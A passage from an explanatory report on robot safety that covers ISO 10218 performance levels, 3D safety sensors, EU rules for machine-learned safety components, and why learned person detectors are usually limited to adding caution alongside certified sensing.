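The formula assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m while the robot reacts and stops, 56 cm more than the calculation allows. The formula also assumes that the sensor detects the person, because no value of Z_d can compensate for a missed detection.

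### What the robot standard now requires

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, used to demand PL d for safety-related control functions in general. It also demanded category 3, which means that a single fault must not disable the protection. The edition that ISO (2025) published in February 2025 largely replaces this blanket rule with a default level for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists several:

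- Emergency stop: PL c or SIL 1.
- Protective stop, which a scanner or light curtain triggers: PL d or SIL 2.
- Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s: PL d or SIL 2.

A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only PL b. Part 2 of the standard also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring and the limits on contact force. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required a few.

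The default performance level applies to the safety function, whatever technology performs it. If a camera with a learned perception model is the only device that triggers the protective stop, the camera, controller and brakes together must reach PL d, just as a light curtain, controller and brakes would.

### What 3D cameras and radar add

A flat scanner near the floor detects legs but not an arm reaching in above them. Certified 3D sensors cover a volume. SICK's safeVisionary2, a camera that times reflected light to measure depth, is rated PL c. That is one level below the default for a robot's protective stop, so a designer who relied on it alone would need the fuller risk assessment. Inxpect's safety radars are rated PL d and SIL 2. They detect movement, including the slight movements of someone standing still, and work through dust and smoke that would block a camera's view.

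These devices still report only that something is present or moving in a zone. Their ratings do not cover identifying it as a person, telling whether that person has noticed the robot, or predicting where they will walk.

A 3D sensor also has blind spots. If it hangs above the robot, a large object carried beneath it hides everything below. DGUV's remedy is to extend the detection zone upwards in a cone to the sensor, so that anything blocking the view triggers a stop. This is the simplest form of treating hidden space cautiously. The zone must also stop above the floor, because measurement errors would otherwise make the sensor treat the floor as an obstacle. If the gap is more than 20 cm high, someone could get underneath undetected.

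People also adapt to the zones. In studies described by DGUV, some operators kept extra distance from the zone's edge, while others took shortcuts through the zone when a stop barely inconvenienced them. A zone that extends into a natural walking route therefore causes more stops and gives workers a reason to bypass it.

### Learned safety functions in standards and law

No finished international standard explains how to assign a performance level to a learned person detector. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes methods and risks. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard a machine controlled by AI. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the specification's guidance will cover both arrangements.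 Comments on a committee draft of the specification's examples closed on 11 April 2026.

European law will treat the two kinds of sensor differently from 20 January 2027, when the European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. The regulation's first annex lists ordinary devices that detect people in Part B and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in Part A. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers of Part A products must always involve a notified body, an independent product assessor. Manufacturers of Part B products may certify their own if they fully apply harmonised standards (those the Commission has listed as a way to show compliance) that cover every relevant requirement.

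Readers of the regulation disagree about whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory is "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, says it is, because the behaviour evolved during training. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine-learned safety functions and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, and such a network seems to have only the first. The dispute may matter little to manufacturers for now, because even in Part B a learned detector would need assessment by a notified body as long as no harmonised standard covers it.

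The regulation also requires a protective device to stop the moving parts if one of its components fails. This rule suits a light curtain, whose dangerous faults are broken parts, but a network can overlook a person in a dark coat even when no component has failed. Another rule requires that errors in control logic not lead to hazardous situations. A missed person plainly could lead to one, but the rule sets no numerical limit.

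More detailed rules for AI will come later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moves the main requirements for high-risk AI in machines, such as vision systems that detect people, out of the EU's AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write those requirements in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

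Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because workers can die if such AI fails. The European Union also postponed the AI Act's own rules for these products to August 2028, so the timetable alone does not weaken workers' protection. How well the new rules protect workers will depend on what the Commission writes. The British government expects few machines to qualify as high-risk at present, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

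The status of ISO 10218 is also temporary. The European Commission listed it as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, but under the directive that expires in January. In April, the Commission was reviewing about 670 standards for listing under the new regulation, and planned to add restrictions where the standards don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

### Could testing give a learned detector a rating?

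The main argument for certified sensing is that a very low failure rate is hard to prove by testing. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a team needs about three million hours without one. A single robot running continuously would take more than 340 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would take about six months, but the result would apply only if nobody retrained the network in that time and the next warehouse resembled the ones in the test.

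Ordinary detection accuracy falls far short of the failure rate that PL d requires. If a detector misses one person in 10,000 and a robot meets 20 people an hour, the detector misses someone every 500 hours on average. If every miss were dangerous, that rate would be 2,000 times the PL d limit. Thumm and colleagues calculated a rate below the limit for their learned predictor of body positions, but only in a simulation where the person was rarely in the arm's path.

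Supporters of learned perception can reply that a rating covers only what the sensor was built to detect. If a worker leans over a floor-level scanner's beam and the robot hits their head, this is not a scanner failure under the standard. Suppose workers approach a robot in ways its scanner can't detect 100 times a year. Even a perfect scanner would miss all 100 approaches, while a camera that detects 95% of them would miss five. Adding an unrated detector could therefore prevent more injuries than lowering the scanner's failure rate further. This is a good argument for adding the camera, but not for removing the scanner.

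### Letting learned perception only add caution

A common compromise is to let the learned system slow or stop the robot but never override the certified one. If the certified system permits a speed v_c and the learned system permits v_l, the robot moves at the lower of the two. When the learned system misses someone, v_l is too high, but the robot still moves no faster than v_c, the limit it would have without the learned system.

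Added caution can save time by preventing stops. In the earlier example, the robot had to stop if anyone came within 1.80 m. If a camera detects a person approaching and the robot slows to 0.25 m/s in advance, the required distance falls to 1.22 m with the same braking strength, so someone who passes 1.5 m away no longer triggers a stop. The certified system has to confirm the lower speed with its own monitor before it shrinks the zone. If the camera misses the person, the robot keeps its full speed and full zone, and makes a stop that slowing down would have avoided.

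The larger gains in productivity would come from letting learned perception cancel unnecessary stops. Suppose a scanner stops a robot 40 times an hour, 38 times for pallets and twice for people. A classifier that cancelled the stops for pallets would eliminate nearly all the delay. But if it mistook one person in 10,000 for a pallet, it would cancel a necessary stop once every 5,000 hours, a rate 200 times the limit for PL d. Bansal and colleagues made a similar trade when they let their car's safety layer use learned lane boundaries to ignore obstacles in other lanes.

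The rule also assumes that stopping is safe. If stopping is dangerous, as it is for a drone in flight, a false alarm from the learned system can cause an accident that the certified system would not have caused.

The compromise is hardest to maintain for robots that handle objects in homes. A robot fetching a cup from a crowded table can't stop whenever something enters a zone around its gripper, because the cup has to enter that zone. The cup must therefore be exempt from the rule, and in systems such as the one in *Your Model Already Knows*, a learned model chooses which object to exempt. If that model mistakes a hand for the cup, the filter stops protecting the hand. Limits on the arm's speed and force would still reduce the injury, because they don't depend on what the model identified.
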